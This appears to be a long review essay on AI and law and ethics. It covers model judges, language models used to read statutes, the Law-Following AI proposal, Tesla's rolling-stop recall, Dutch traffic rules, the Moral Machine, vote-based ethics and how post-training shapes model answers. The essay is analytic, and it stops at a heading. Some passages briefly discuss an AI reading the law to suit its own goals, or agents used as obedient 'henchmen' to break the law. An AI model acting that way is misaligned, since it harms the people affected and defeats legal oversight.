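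In *Mere Machines*, Showalter (2026) goes further and argues that on the original understanding of the US Constitution, the ideal judge would be a machine that consistently reached correct decisions and gave good reasons for them. His claim is about a hypothetical machine, so evidence that present models fail does not refute it. But his argument needs an account of "correct", which is what people would dispute in South Dakota.

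Posner and Saran lean towards the other reading, that judges are right to depart from rules when following them would lead to a bad result. No legislature can foresee every case, and a judge who sees that a rule would ruin someone for no good purpose may find a way round it. They point to the students as support. Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experienced judges are better at judging than students, and GPT-4o decides like a student, its formalism looks like inexperience.

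This argument is weaker than it looks, because people may prefer experienced judges for managing trials well and assessing witnesses shrewdly, without believing they are better at every part of the job. Students could be worse judges overall and still be better at following a precedent. The accident experiment doesn't support the argument either, because the judges departed from the assumed answer about half the time without favouring the more sympathetic party. If they were correcting injustices, they were not guided by sympathy for the injured or the accused.

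Sympathy is also a risky guide. A judge who can be moved by a defendant's remorse may also respond to the defendant's accent or religion, and the decision will not show which of these influenced it. Defending the departures would require a standard for good outcomes that does not come from the judges.

The judges did not disclose what influenced them, which is a problem even if they decided correctly. If a judge explains why applying a rule would be unjust in a particular case, the losing side can appeal and the legislature can amend the rule. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote about precedent and policy, so nobody reading their opinions could have challenged the effect of the defendant's character. Posner objects to AI judges partly because the reasons they give may not be what produced the decision, but on this evidence the objection applies to human judges too.

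Human judges also belong to an institution. Other courts review their rulings, and the public can hold them to account in ways it cannot with a model. For close cases, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That is a reason to prefer human judges even if a machine would reach the same verdicts. The issue may arise in private arbitration before it reaches the courts, because the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform.

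Some philosophers would reject even a machine that had learned to depart from the rules exactly when a good judge would. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that its verdict would result from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. A defendant could fairly complain that nobody had considered the reasons that mattered in his case. The argument is strongest against models like the one that used surnames. It is weaker against a system that derives its answer from the statute, as the nationality program does. We would need evidence about what happens inside GPT-5 to know which of these it resembles.

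### Asking a model what words mean

Some judges have used language models for a smaller task, finding the ordinary meaning of a word. One question in a 2024 insurance case before a US appeals court was whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and wrote about it in a separate opinion, although the answer did not decide the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, criticizes this practice, which its supporters call generative interpretation.

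American judges often hold that a legal text means what ordinary speakers would take it to mean. This bridge premise comes from the law itself. If a judge accepts it, a fact about how people use "landscaping" can help settle what an insurer owes, and a good forecast of ordinary usage becomes legal evidence. Newsom trusted the models because their training data range from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads.

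Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether the forecasts are good in *Not ready for the bench*. They used 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation device counts as a car "accessory", on which 1,338 Americans had already given their opinions. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine formats, none of which changed what the policy covered. One format asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Others swapped the order of the options, asked whether he was not covered, or asked whether the model disagreed that he was covered.

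The models' verdicts depended heavily on the format of the question. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict in all nine formats. Correlations with human opinion were weak to moderate and also varied with the format. On the plain yes-or-no question, six models each gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes.

Some of this instability comes from models giving the same answer however the question is worded. A model that always answered "yes", or "A" when the options had letters, would find the policyholder covered in five formats and not covered in four. One of the smallest models, an instruction-trained Llama with a billion parameters, had this five-to-four split on 129 disputes. GPT-4 was much more consistent, giving the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 disputes, but in all nine for only five disputes.

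None of the 15 was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, so these results may not apply to GPT-5. The experiment also did not test the nine formats on people, whose answers also depend on the question, as Balagopalan and colleagues found when they compared factual answers with verdicts. Still, a judge who asks a model one question once can't tell whether a slightly different question would have reversed the answer, so she should at least try several.

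Other evidence is more favourable to the models. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, compared people and models on what counts as reasonable behaviour, a test that courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. Some models reproduced patterns in people's judgements, such as giving more weight to social cues than to the economic efficiency of a precaution, although legal textbooks emphasize efficiency. Some models may therefore be able to forecast ordinary people's judgements on some questions.

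Pruss and Allen (2025) would object even to an accurate forecast. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, they argue that applying a legal term always involves a prescriptive judgement, and that consulting a model hides the judge's choices without removing them. In the trampoline case, a judge could ask what "landscaping" means, or whether a family would expect a landscaper's insurance to cover a trampoline he had installed. Ordinary speakers might answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and no survey shows which question the judge should ask.

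Their other objection is that voters choose the legislators who pass statutes, but nobody elected the people whose sentences ended up in the training data or authorized them to decide what a statute means. A supporter of ordinary meaning can reply that legislators wrote the statute in ordinary language and expected people to read it that way. This justifies some attention to usage, but it does not help when ordinary speakers disagree.

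### Choosing an action and judging it afterwards

A judge assesses what somebody has done, while an automated system that has to obey the law must choose what to do next. In *Beyond the Digital Judge*, Ceci and Bianculli call the first task compliance checking and the second a compliance choice, and they argue that research on AI and law has mostly ignored the second.

A compliance check determines whether an act broke a norm, usually without considering why the person did it. Courts work with evidence about past events, and when that evidence is insufficient, they apply rules about the burden of proof. Someone deciding whether to comply has to act on incomplete information about what will happen, how a court would later interpret the law, and what else is at stake.

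One way to decide whether to obey a rule is to calculate the expected penalty. Ceci and Bianculli give the example of a bus passenger who faces a €10 fine and a 10 per cent chance of inspection. The expected penalty is €1, so if a ticket costs more than that, riding without one saves money on average. Holmes's bad man would reason this way. A compliance checker would report only that the passenger broke the rule, whether or not an inspector got on.

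People also break laws for reasons other than gain. It may be impossible to obey two conflicting rules, or a safety rule may make a particular job more dangerous. Ceci and Bianculli cite a review in which a quarter of the papers surveyed described breaches as positive, for example because they improved safety. They conclude that a machine that treats all breaches alike would be dangerous, and they criticize designs that make forbidden actions unavailable.

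The main case is a doctor who helped patients die in a country where this was a crime unless the sole purpose was to relieve pain. He argued that relieving pain was his purpose, and juries acquitted him several times. Later he gave the lethal injection himself and publicly admitted it, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. When he chose to act, there was no verdict yet, so he had to decide how to read the exception, and his values influenced both his reading and his choice.

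The case also shows a danger in letting a machine weigh the law against its other aims. Ceci and Bianculli observe that people tend to interpret the law so that it permits what they want to do. A convenient interpretation could likewise help a machine reach its goal, whereas a judge is supposed to interpret the law without caring who wins. GPT-5 earned its perfect score on a task where it had no goal that depended on the result, so the score is weak evidence of how the same model would interpret a law that conflicted with its goals.

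### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for tell them to. The proposal is for high-stakes settings, above all government, and covers a broad set of laws such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their employer and will break the law for him. An official who wants to spy on his opponents now needs staff to do it, some of whom may refuse, but he could use obedient agents instead.

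O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can already reason about laws in ordinary language, including vague ones, so they do not want to translate statutes into code the way Sergot and colleagues did. The accident experiment gives this view some support because GPT-5 handled a standard as reliably as a rule, but the researchers had decided in advance what the standard required.

A law-following agent cannot reason like the bus passenger. The 10 per cent chance of inspection is irrelevant to it, because the ride is unlawful whether or not anyone checks. But the chance that a court with all the facts would find a plan illegal is relevant. If a lawyer puts that chance at 30 per cent, the agent needs to know whether that is enough to refuse. The 30 per cent is a prediction in Holmes's sense, but somebody must set the threshold for refusing, and might reasonably set it lower for wiretapping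 a journalist than for filing a form late.

Existing law also does not fit AI agents well. Many crimes require intention or knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent has either. Legal duties normally fall on people and companies, so an agent may have no legal duties to breach. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that legislatures should impose duties on AI agents directly, and compare this with the invention of the company as a legal person. Courts would still have to decide what counts as an agent's intention.

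Ceci and Bianculli raise the more basic objection that some laws are bad and breaking the law is sometimes good. Societies also tolerate a lot of minor lawbreaking, and agents that never broke a rule could make life much stricter than legislators intended. Limiting the duty to serious laws in high-stakes settings removes many of the trivial cases. An agent that refuses to break the law itself is also easier to defend than one that polices everyone else.

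The limit does not deal with serious laws that are unjust. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 could compel citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. An agent that merely refused illegal orders would not have to volunteer to help, but it would refuse to hide anyone and would have no legal ground to refuse a marshal's order to search. A designer could add an exception for grave injustice, but the agent would then need a moral standard as well as a legal one, and an official who wanted it to break the law could try to persuade it that the exception applied.

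## What should an automated car do when drivers, the law and public opinion disagree?

An automated car is easier to design to follow the law than an AI agent that works for a government, because traffic codes are fairly short and mostly give concrete instructions. Researchers can also watch what drivers do and ask the public what it wants, then compare both with the traffic code. The three differ often enough that manufacturers and governments have already had to choose between them.

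### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released a software update that let some of its cars roll through stop signs. The cars ran Full Self-Driving (Beta), a system that steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision. Tesla later described the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. A car rolled through only if it met seven conditions:

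- somebody had enabled the function in the car's settings;
- the junction was an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign;
- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
- it had a good enough view on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

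Unless Tesla's conditions were met, the car came to a complete stop. A program trained by behavioural cloning would have rolled wherever drivers usually roll, even with a poor view. Tesla's conditions are closer to the reasoning of a careful driver who breaks the rule only when she thinks nobody could get hurt. If the car had recognized that the hedge in the crossroads example blocked its view, it would have stopped.

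NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and Tesla then decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. Tesla disabled the rolling stop with another software update, sent over the air so that owners did not have to visit a garage.

Tesla's official reason for the recall was safety. It wrote in the form that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, and NHTSA (2022) gave much the same reason when it acknowledged the recall. Tesla did not mention traffic law in the form, although Motor Authority, a car news site, pointed out that rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most states.

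Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths caused by the function. This is weak evidence that rolling was safe, because the form does not give the number of times that cars rolled through. If cars roll n times without a collision, the true collision rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval), or three per million after a million rolls. The form also does not compare the risk of rolling with that of stopping, which can cause a collision if, for example, the driver behind expects the car to keep moving.

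Two of the conditions also depend on what the car detected, and it may have missed someone. A full stop gives the sensors more time to find a pedestrian and the pedestrian more time to notice the car. As in the merging-traffic example, the risk depends partly on what other people expect, since someone who relies on every car to stop may step into the road. The recall therefore seems reasonable even if most rolls were harmless. If Tesla thinks a quiet junction doesn't need stop signs, it can ask the authorities to replace them, which would let human drivers roll through too.

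After the function was disabled, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was recalling all 362,758 vehicles with the software, under pressure from NHTSA, because the cars could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely, or ignore speed limits. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas after reports that cars using the software had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. Two months later Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software because its cars had passed school buses that had stopped for children. Few people would defend this driving, so these later cases are more about reliability than about a conflict between law and practice.

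A police officer who stops an empty car has no driver to fine. California law has therefore allowed officers, since July 2026, to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### Why traffic law is hard to program

An engineer who decides that the car should always obey the law still has to work out what the law requires. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) discusses a 2017 study of this problem in the Netherlands by Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law. Dutch traffic rules are a favourable case because they are precise by legal standards and rarely change, but they still contain exceptions, conflicts and vague terms.

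Suppose a car is in a traffic jam on a Dutch motorway and the left lane is moving faster. Three rules apply:

- Drivers must keep as far right as possible (Article 3).
- In a motorway traffic jam, they need not keep to the rightmost lane (Article 13).
- Road users must follow the instructions of authorized officials, such as police officers (Article 82).

Article 13 takes priority over Article 3, because a specific rule defeats a general one. The car may therefore move left. If a police officer then directs it back into the right lane, it has to obey, because another article gives officials' instructions priority over the rules. A designer can program these priorities directly, or turn them into explicit exceptions:

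must keep right ← public road ∧ ¬motorway jam ∧ ¬officer directs otherwise

may choose a lane ← motorway jam ∧ ¬officer directs otherwise.

The explicit version is longer, but an inspector can see which conditions make a manoeuvre lawful without working through the priorities again. In either version, the logic is easier than getting the car to recognize a police officer and understand her gestures. In 2014, Google's experimental car detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels, so it could avoid hitting an officer but could not tell that she was directing traffic. Sensors and software have improved a great deal since then, but better recognition does not settle what vague terms mean.

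For example, a driver must stop at a yellow light unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A government could make this precise by requiring a car to stop if it can do so without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, and ignoring reaction time, the car would then have to stop if it was more than 32 metres from the line. But someone has to choose this limit, and with a higher one, fewer cars would cross late but the risk of rear-end crashes would increase.

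Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act causes more difficulty because it forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic and overrides the more specific rules. A car can therefore obey every specific rule and still break the law. In a similar case in California, police stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety.

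Sometimes it is better to break a specific rule. If a vehicle is blocking the lane and nothing is coming the other way, passing it may be sensible even where road markings forbid changing lanes. The law may also excuse the breach. Under a general principle of Dutch law, a driver may go through a red light if it is safe and necessary to get a wounded person to hospital. Dutch law might therefore excuse the driver with the bleeding passenger, even though the traffic code alone would not.

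Prakken concludes that law and ethics almost coincide in traffic, because both aim at safe and efficient travel. This seems slightly too strong, because he also says that driving a few miles an hour over the limit in a queue of equally fast cars is illegal but socially acceptable. An engineer still has to decide whether the automated car should do the same.

He compares three ways to make a car follow the law:

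| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regimentation | Engineers rule out unlawful behaviour before the car goes on the road | They cannot foresee every situation |
| Reasoning | The car works out what the law requires as it drives | It has to interpret vague terms without a human |
| Training | The car practises on many examples until it behaves lawfully | Tests cannot guarantee lawful behaviour in new situations |

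All three designs need a formal version of traffic law. The reasoning car uses it to choose an action, while engineers need it to check the other two. Past court decisions are less useful because Dutch rulings on accidents are too few and too varied for a car to learn a reliable rule from them. Prakken therefore favours common standards for vague terms, which governments and manufacturers could develop together, perhaps with help from insurers.

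Researchers have since built parts of the reasoning design. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes a system by Bhuiyan that encodes the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a deontic logic where stronger rules can override weaker ones. The system determines whether overtaking is safe, and experts interpreted its results in simulated traffic.

A 2021 German law requires a driverless car to put itself into a low-risk state, usually by stopping somewhere safe, if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. A remote human supervisor can then approve a way round the obstacle. This lets a person decide whether to make an exception, but the car may hold up traffic until the supervisor responds.

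### The Moral Machine

Dutch court cases hardly ever involve a driver who had to choose which person to hit. Prakken found only one that came close, in which a driver swerved to avoid a deer and crashed into another car. Courts mostly ask whether a driver should have been more careful earlier, and Prakken thinks researchers should focus on that question too. However, the best-known study of public opinion on automated cars is about a car that can no longer avoid killing someone.

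*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made on a website. Each decision concerned a car whose brakes had failed. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 accidents in a row.

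The accidents varied in nine factors, setting people against pets, passengers against pedestrians, larger groups against smaller ones, women against men, young against old, law-abiding pedestrians against jaywalkers, fit people against less fit people, people of high social status against people of low status, and staying on course against swerving. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare one side than the other. The strongest preferences were for people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

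The figure for age was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young roughly three times in four. It does not show how many thought age should count. The figure would be 0.49 if 49 per cent of visitors always favoured the young and the rest chose at random because they thought age irrelevant, or if about 75 per cent always favoured the young and the rest always favoured the old. The website did not let visitors answer that the car should ignore age.

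Of the visitors, 492,921 also gave details such as their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. These traits made little difference to their preferences and reversed none of them. Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters: a Western one that includes North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one that includes much of Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

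People chose to visit the website, so even a very large number of answers may not represent opinion in their countries. Kim and colleagues also object to the website's name and suggest "Opinions about a Machine", because the site collects views and does not show what is moral.

Awad and colleagues argue that people will refuse to use automated cars whose ethics they reject, and so will lose the benefits. This gives a government a reason to know what people think even when it believes they are wrong, though Awad and colleagues do not claim that it must follow these opinions. However, clicks on a website are indirect evidence of what people would buy or accept on their roads.

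### Germany's ban on counting age

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional court judge led the group, which also included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. It gives human life priority over animals and property, as most visitors to the Moral Machine did. But Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

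The 2021 law adopted the central part of this ban. When an accident unavoidably puts one life or another at risk, the car's software must not weigh the lives differently based on personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore could not program cars in Germany to spare children over adults, even if most Germans wanted this.

Awad and colleagues warn that a government with such a ban will have to explain it and will face a strong backlash when an automated car kills children to avoid adults. Supporters of giving children priority can argue that a child usually loses more years of life, while supporters of the ban can reply that everyone has an equal claim to protection, regardless of how long they have left to live. The survey can't settle this disagreement, and a minister who used it to justify sparing children would have to explain why the same visitors' preference for executives over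 homeless people should not count.

Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish a policy that lowers everyone's risk from a decision to sacrifice a particular person. Suppose a new braking program cuts deaths from ten to six a year among a million road users who face equal risks. Each of them becomes safer, although nobody can say in advance who will die. A decision to run over one identified pedestrian to save two others does not lower her risk.

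Even a program that doesn't use age as an input may affect age groups differently. Older people are more likely to die from a given impact, so a car that minimized expected deaths using accurate injury forecasts might steer towards a younger person. A car that ignored frailty might kill more people. The ban on weighing physical constitution suggests that the car should ignore frailty, but the aim of reducing injuries seems to favour considering it.

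The Commission did not think rules could resolve every dilemma, and wrote in Rule 8 that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may decide afterwards that she was not to blame. An engineer has to choose in advance, without knowing the circumstances. The Commission therefore put most weight on preventing dilemmas, through defensive driving, better brakes and safer roads.

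### From answers to votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried to turn Moral Machine answers into instructions. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, treating each person as a voter. Their system would apply only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle what to do.

The system first learns a list of weights, β, for each voter. An outcome x is a list of features, such as how many children or doctors it involves. The model predicts that the voter will prefer x to another outcome z with probability

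P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)).

The expression in brackets is the difference between the outcomes, and multiplying it by the weights gives the difference in score. The function Φ, from the bell-shaped normal distribution, converts this difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a score that is higher by 1 gives 84 per cent.

A car has no time to consult 1.3 million voters' models in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore average the voters' weights beforehand, and the car picks the outcome that scores highest under the average. In this invented example, three voters consider whether a car should save two adults or one child.

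| Voter | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for two adults | Score for one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Cleo | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Ana and Ben favour the adults, so a simple majority vote would save the adults. The averaged model saves the child, because Cleo favours the child by 5, while Ana and Ben favour the adults by only 1 each.

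Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once there is a single model of this kind, many common voting rules select the top-scoring outcome, so the designer does not have to choose among them. But the choice to average the models matters more, and it has already let Cleo outvote the other two. Her weight may also be high only because she answers more consistently, not because she cares more.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a vote based on the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for the vote, but this agreement does not measure how accurate the individual models are.

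The designer needs a bridge premise to conclude that the car ought to save the child, which Kim and colleagues put as "The option with the highest points is the right thing to do". They class the system as a hybrid because they read this premise as a principle of maximizing overall utility, but they consider the premise questionable. It doesn't protect fairness or individual rights, so a large enough majority could always direct harm towards the same minority. The premise also seems less utilitarian than they suggest, because utilitarians usually count what happens to the people in the accident, while the scores record what website visitors preferred. A pedestrian who would die has no more influence on the scores than anyone else, and none if she never visited the site.

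Voters could also manipulate the result. If Ana always answered as if an adult's life had a weight of 4, the average score for two adults would rise to 5.33 and the car would save them. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method but warns that voters must not be able to gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that voters may know little about the dilemmas or answer carelessly. They expect much of this noise to cancel out, but shared prejudices would remain. The system also had to estimate 23 weights for each voter from only about 14 choices. In a simulation with just ten features and five possible outcomes, the method identified the correct winner only 84.3 per cent of the time, even with 30 choices per voter. Later work improved the predictions by assuming that voters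 resemble one another.

They also question whether features such as gender or profession should affect who lives, and they note that the dilemmas leave out the probability and severity of injuries, which a real car would have to estimate. They want later versions to add ethical and legal principles and to use the vote only where those principles don't determine the choice. In Germany, for example, a designer would have to remove the separate weights for adults and children before the car made any choice.

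The method may suit decisions that are less urgent and affect the voters more directly. Some of the same researchers used it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, to decide which organizations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom made as many as 100 choices, and the models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. They knew the service and had to live with its decisions, so they have a better claim to set its rules than website visitors have to decide whom a car in another country should hit.

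## Do today's language models describe people or prescribe conduct?

Many people now take moral questions to language models. Developers first train a model to reproduce what people write. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it to behave as its designers want. Its answers come from this training, not from a vote as in the system that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for cars. A model can therefore contain a lot of information about what people do and still advise users to do something else.

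### From predicting text to giving answers

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each word in a huge collection of text from the words before it. This training lowers the negative log-likelihood, the same score used in behavioural cloning. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that this leads models to reproduce the most common patterns of word use.

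What people write can differ from what they do. Text about stop signs includes driving manuals, court reports and boasts on internet forums, but hardly anyone writes about an uneventful stop. A model that predicted all this text perfectly would continue a manual with the rule and a forum post with an excuse. It could reliably estimate how many drivers roll through stop signs only if somebody had counted them and published the result.

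Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with example answers that show how an assistant should respond. Next, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients, with exp(r) in place of p. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer y would be proportional to

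P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / k),

where P₀ is its probability before the training and k is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a user asks whether to stop at a stop sign on an empty road, and before the training the model gives "Nobody does" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes, stop" a probability of 0.4. The reward model scores them 0 and 2. The probability of "Yes, stop" then rises to 0.83 if k is 1, and to 0.97 if k is 0.5. The model may still contain the information that made "Nobody does" likely, but users will rarely see it unless they ask what drivers do.

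The raters' preferences are facts about the raters, so a model trained on them could be as imitative as Delphi. But developers usually give raters guidelines, and so decide much of what the model learns to do.

### What post-training does to descriptions

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured one drawback of instruction tuning. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of attempts. But it correctly described the 70 to 30 split when asked to do so in a single answer.

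This matters to researchers who simulate a population by asking a model to play one person at a time. Jang and colleagues compared the results with real surveys using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If 60 per cent of drivers roll through a stop sign and every simulated driver rolls, the distance is 0.4. On 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the answers of 100 simulated people differed from the real ones by an average distance of 0.46. Asking the model once how the population would answer cut the distance to 0.22.

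Post-training seems to cause much of the problem. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage, the average distance from the requested percentages was 0.236 after text prediction. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on far more text, mostly computer code, did slightly better than the original, while the version trained to follow instructions did much worse.

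Even the models without post-training were poor at this task, and most of the models tested are now old. The experiments did not measure whether post-training improves a model's advice, but they show that an assistant's usual answer is a bad guide to how much people vary, even when the assistant could describe the variation if asked.

### Written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI both write down their standards, which developers can otherwise leave implicit in the raters' choices. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings. Anthropic's model, Claude, now uses a longer document, known as its constitution, to write training conversations and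 rank possible answers.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 as guidance for the people who produce and rate training data. OpenAI has also trained models on the text of its safety policies. During this training, the model reasons about a policy before it answers, and a second model that is given the policy grades the result.

These methods use the principles to shape many examples, and the model generalizes from those examples. The methods involve nothing like the proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted from hospital robots, so a model can depart from its principles in cases unlike its training.

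The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies mainly on Claude's judgement, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as the one against helping anyone make biological weapons. It leaves open whether a universal ethics exists and doesn't define "right" as what most people approve of. But it tells Claude to act, as a strong default, within norms that most people share, such as those against murder and exploitation. It also tells Claude to suspect that its reasoning has gone wrong if it finds a persuasive argument for violating them.

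This makes ordinary moral opinion a check on argument, much as considered judgements are in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. In a society with a widespread prejudice, the check would also count against a sound argument for reform. Anthropic limits this danger by allowing Claude to reach unconventional conclusions in discussion while expecting it to act conventionally. The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's, since it rules out even white lies.

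Anthropic's constitution and the Model Spec treat law differently. The constitution lists the rule of law among many values to weigh and compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who normally follows the law. Under the constitution, Claude's conscience should also act as a backstop if the law permits something terrible. Recent versions of the Model Spec are stricter and forbid the model to do anything illegal itself. They also leave less to the model's own moral views. By default, the model should answer contested moral questions descriptively, by setting out the main positions fairly, but it should still say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

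### Would a model report a friend?

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) tested whether models distinguish what people do from what they should do. Each prompt described someone who witnesses a crime and asked one of three questions: whether it is right to report it, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?"

The crimes were assault, burglary and fraud, at four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000 with fabricated paperwork. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The three questions, four levels of severity and four levels of closeness make 48 combinations, and the researchers wrote 27 prompts for each, or 1,296 in all. They gave these to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

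For each combination, the researchers calculated the reporting rate, the share of prompts to which a model answered "yes". Every model's median rate was above 0.9 when the question was whether reporting is right. The average rate was about 0.5 when the models were asked whether people report, and it fell as the offender became closer to the witness. The rate averaged above 0.9 when the models were asked what they would do themselves, and these answers followed their judgements of what is right much more closely than their predictions about people.

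In one case, a person witnesses his best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right because personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act. When asked whether people actually report the friend, it answered that they don't, because of loyalty and the pain of betraying him. These models evidently distinguish the two questions. GPT-4o did so less well. When Posner and Saran asked it to predict judges' rulings, it still gave mostly formalist answers.

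The researchers also counted moral words in the models' explanations and found that words about loyalty were more common in the predictions. These counts are crude because the dictionary classes "theft" and "fraud" as words about fairness and "assault" as a word about care, so a model could raise its score by naming the crime. A text classifier that did not depend on counting words produced similar patterns.

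### How much the whistleblower study shows

The reporting rates measure how often the models answered "yes", not what share of witnesses they predicted would report a crime. A model that predicts that 60 per cent of people would report a particular crime should answer "yes" every time it is asked whether people report it, giving a rate of 1 rather than 0.6. An average of 0.5 therefore means that the models answered "yes" to about half the prompts. To measure the predicted share, the researchers would have had to ask for a percentage.

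The question about rightness is also ambiguous. Someone can think it is right to report a brother without thinking it is wrong to keep quiet, because an act can be permissible without being obligatory. Asking "Must the witness report it?" might have produced fewer "yes" answers, especially for a $20 expense claim.

The wording also makes the models' own decisions hard to interpret. The prompt describes the offender as, for example, the witness's brother, and then asks whether "you" report him. A model may interpret "you" as a bystander with no tie to either of them. Ignoring the relationship would then be reasonable, and the answer would not show how the model ranks loyalty against justice.

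The study does not establish that the models' predictions about people are accurate. Four annotators assessed 80 of the scenarios, and their answers correlated with the predictions, though the average difference was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But according to the paper, the annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, so their agreement with the models is weak evidence of what witnesses do. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the annotators were hired or belonged to the research team, and whether each prompt was run once or three times.

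All six models came out before September 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The dilemma also has an answer most people would publicly endorse, which is to report a serious crime. Models might follow their judgements of what is right less closely where opinion is more divided.

The researchers suspect that post-training makes models favour prescriptive answers. They looked for evidence in four versions of OLMo, but the results varied. In one version, the reporting rate was lower for rightness (0.58) than for predicted behaviour (0.75). In two others, it was lowest for predicted behaviour (0.13 and 0.11), higher for the models' own decisions (0.61 and 0.53) and highest for rightness (0.77 and 0.84). All four versions had already been post-trained, so comparing them cannot show how a model behaves without post-training.

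### Is the gap a fault?

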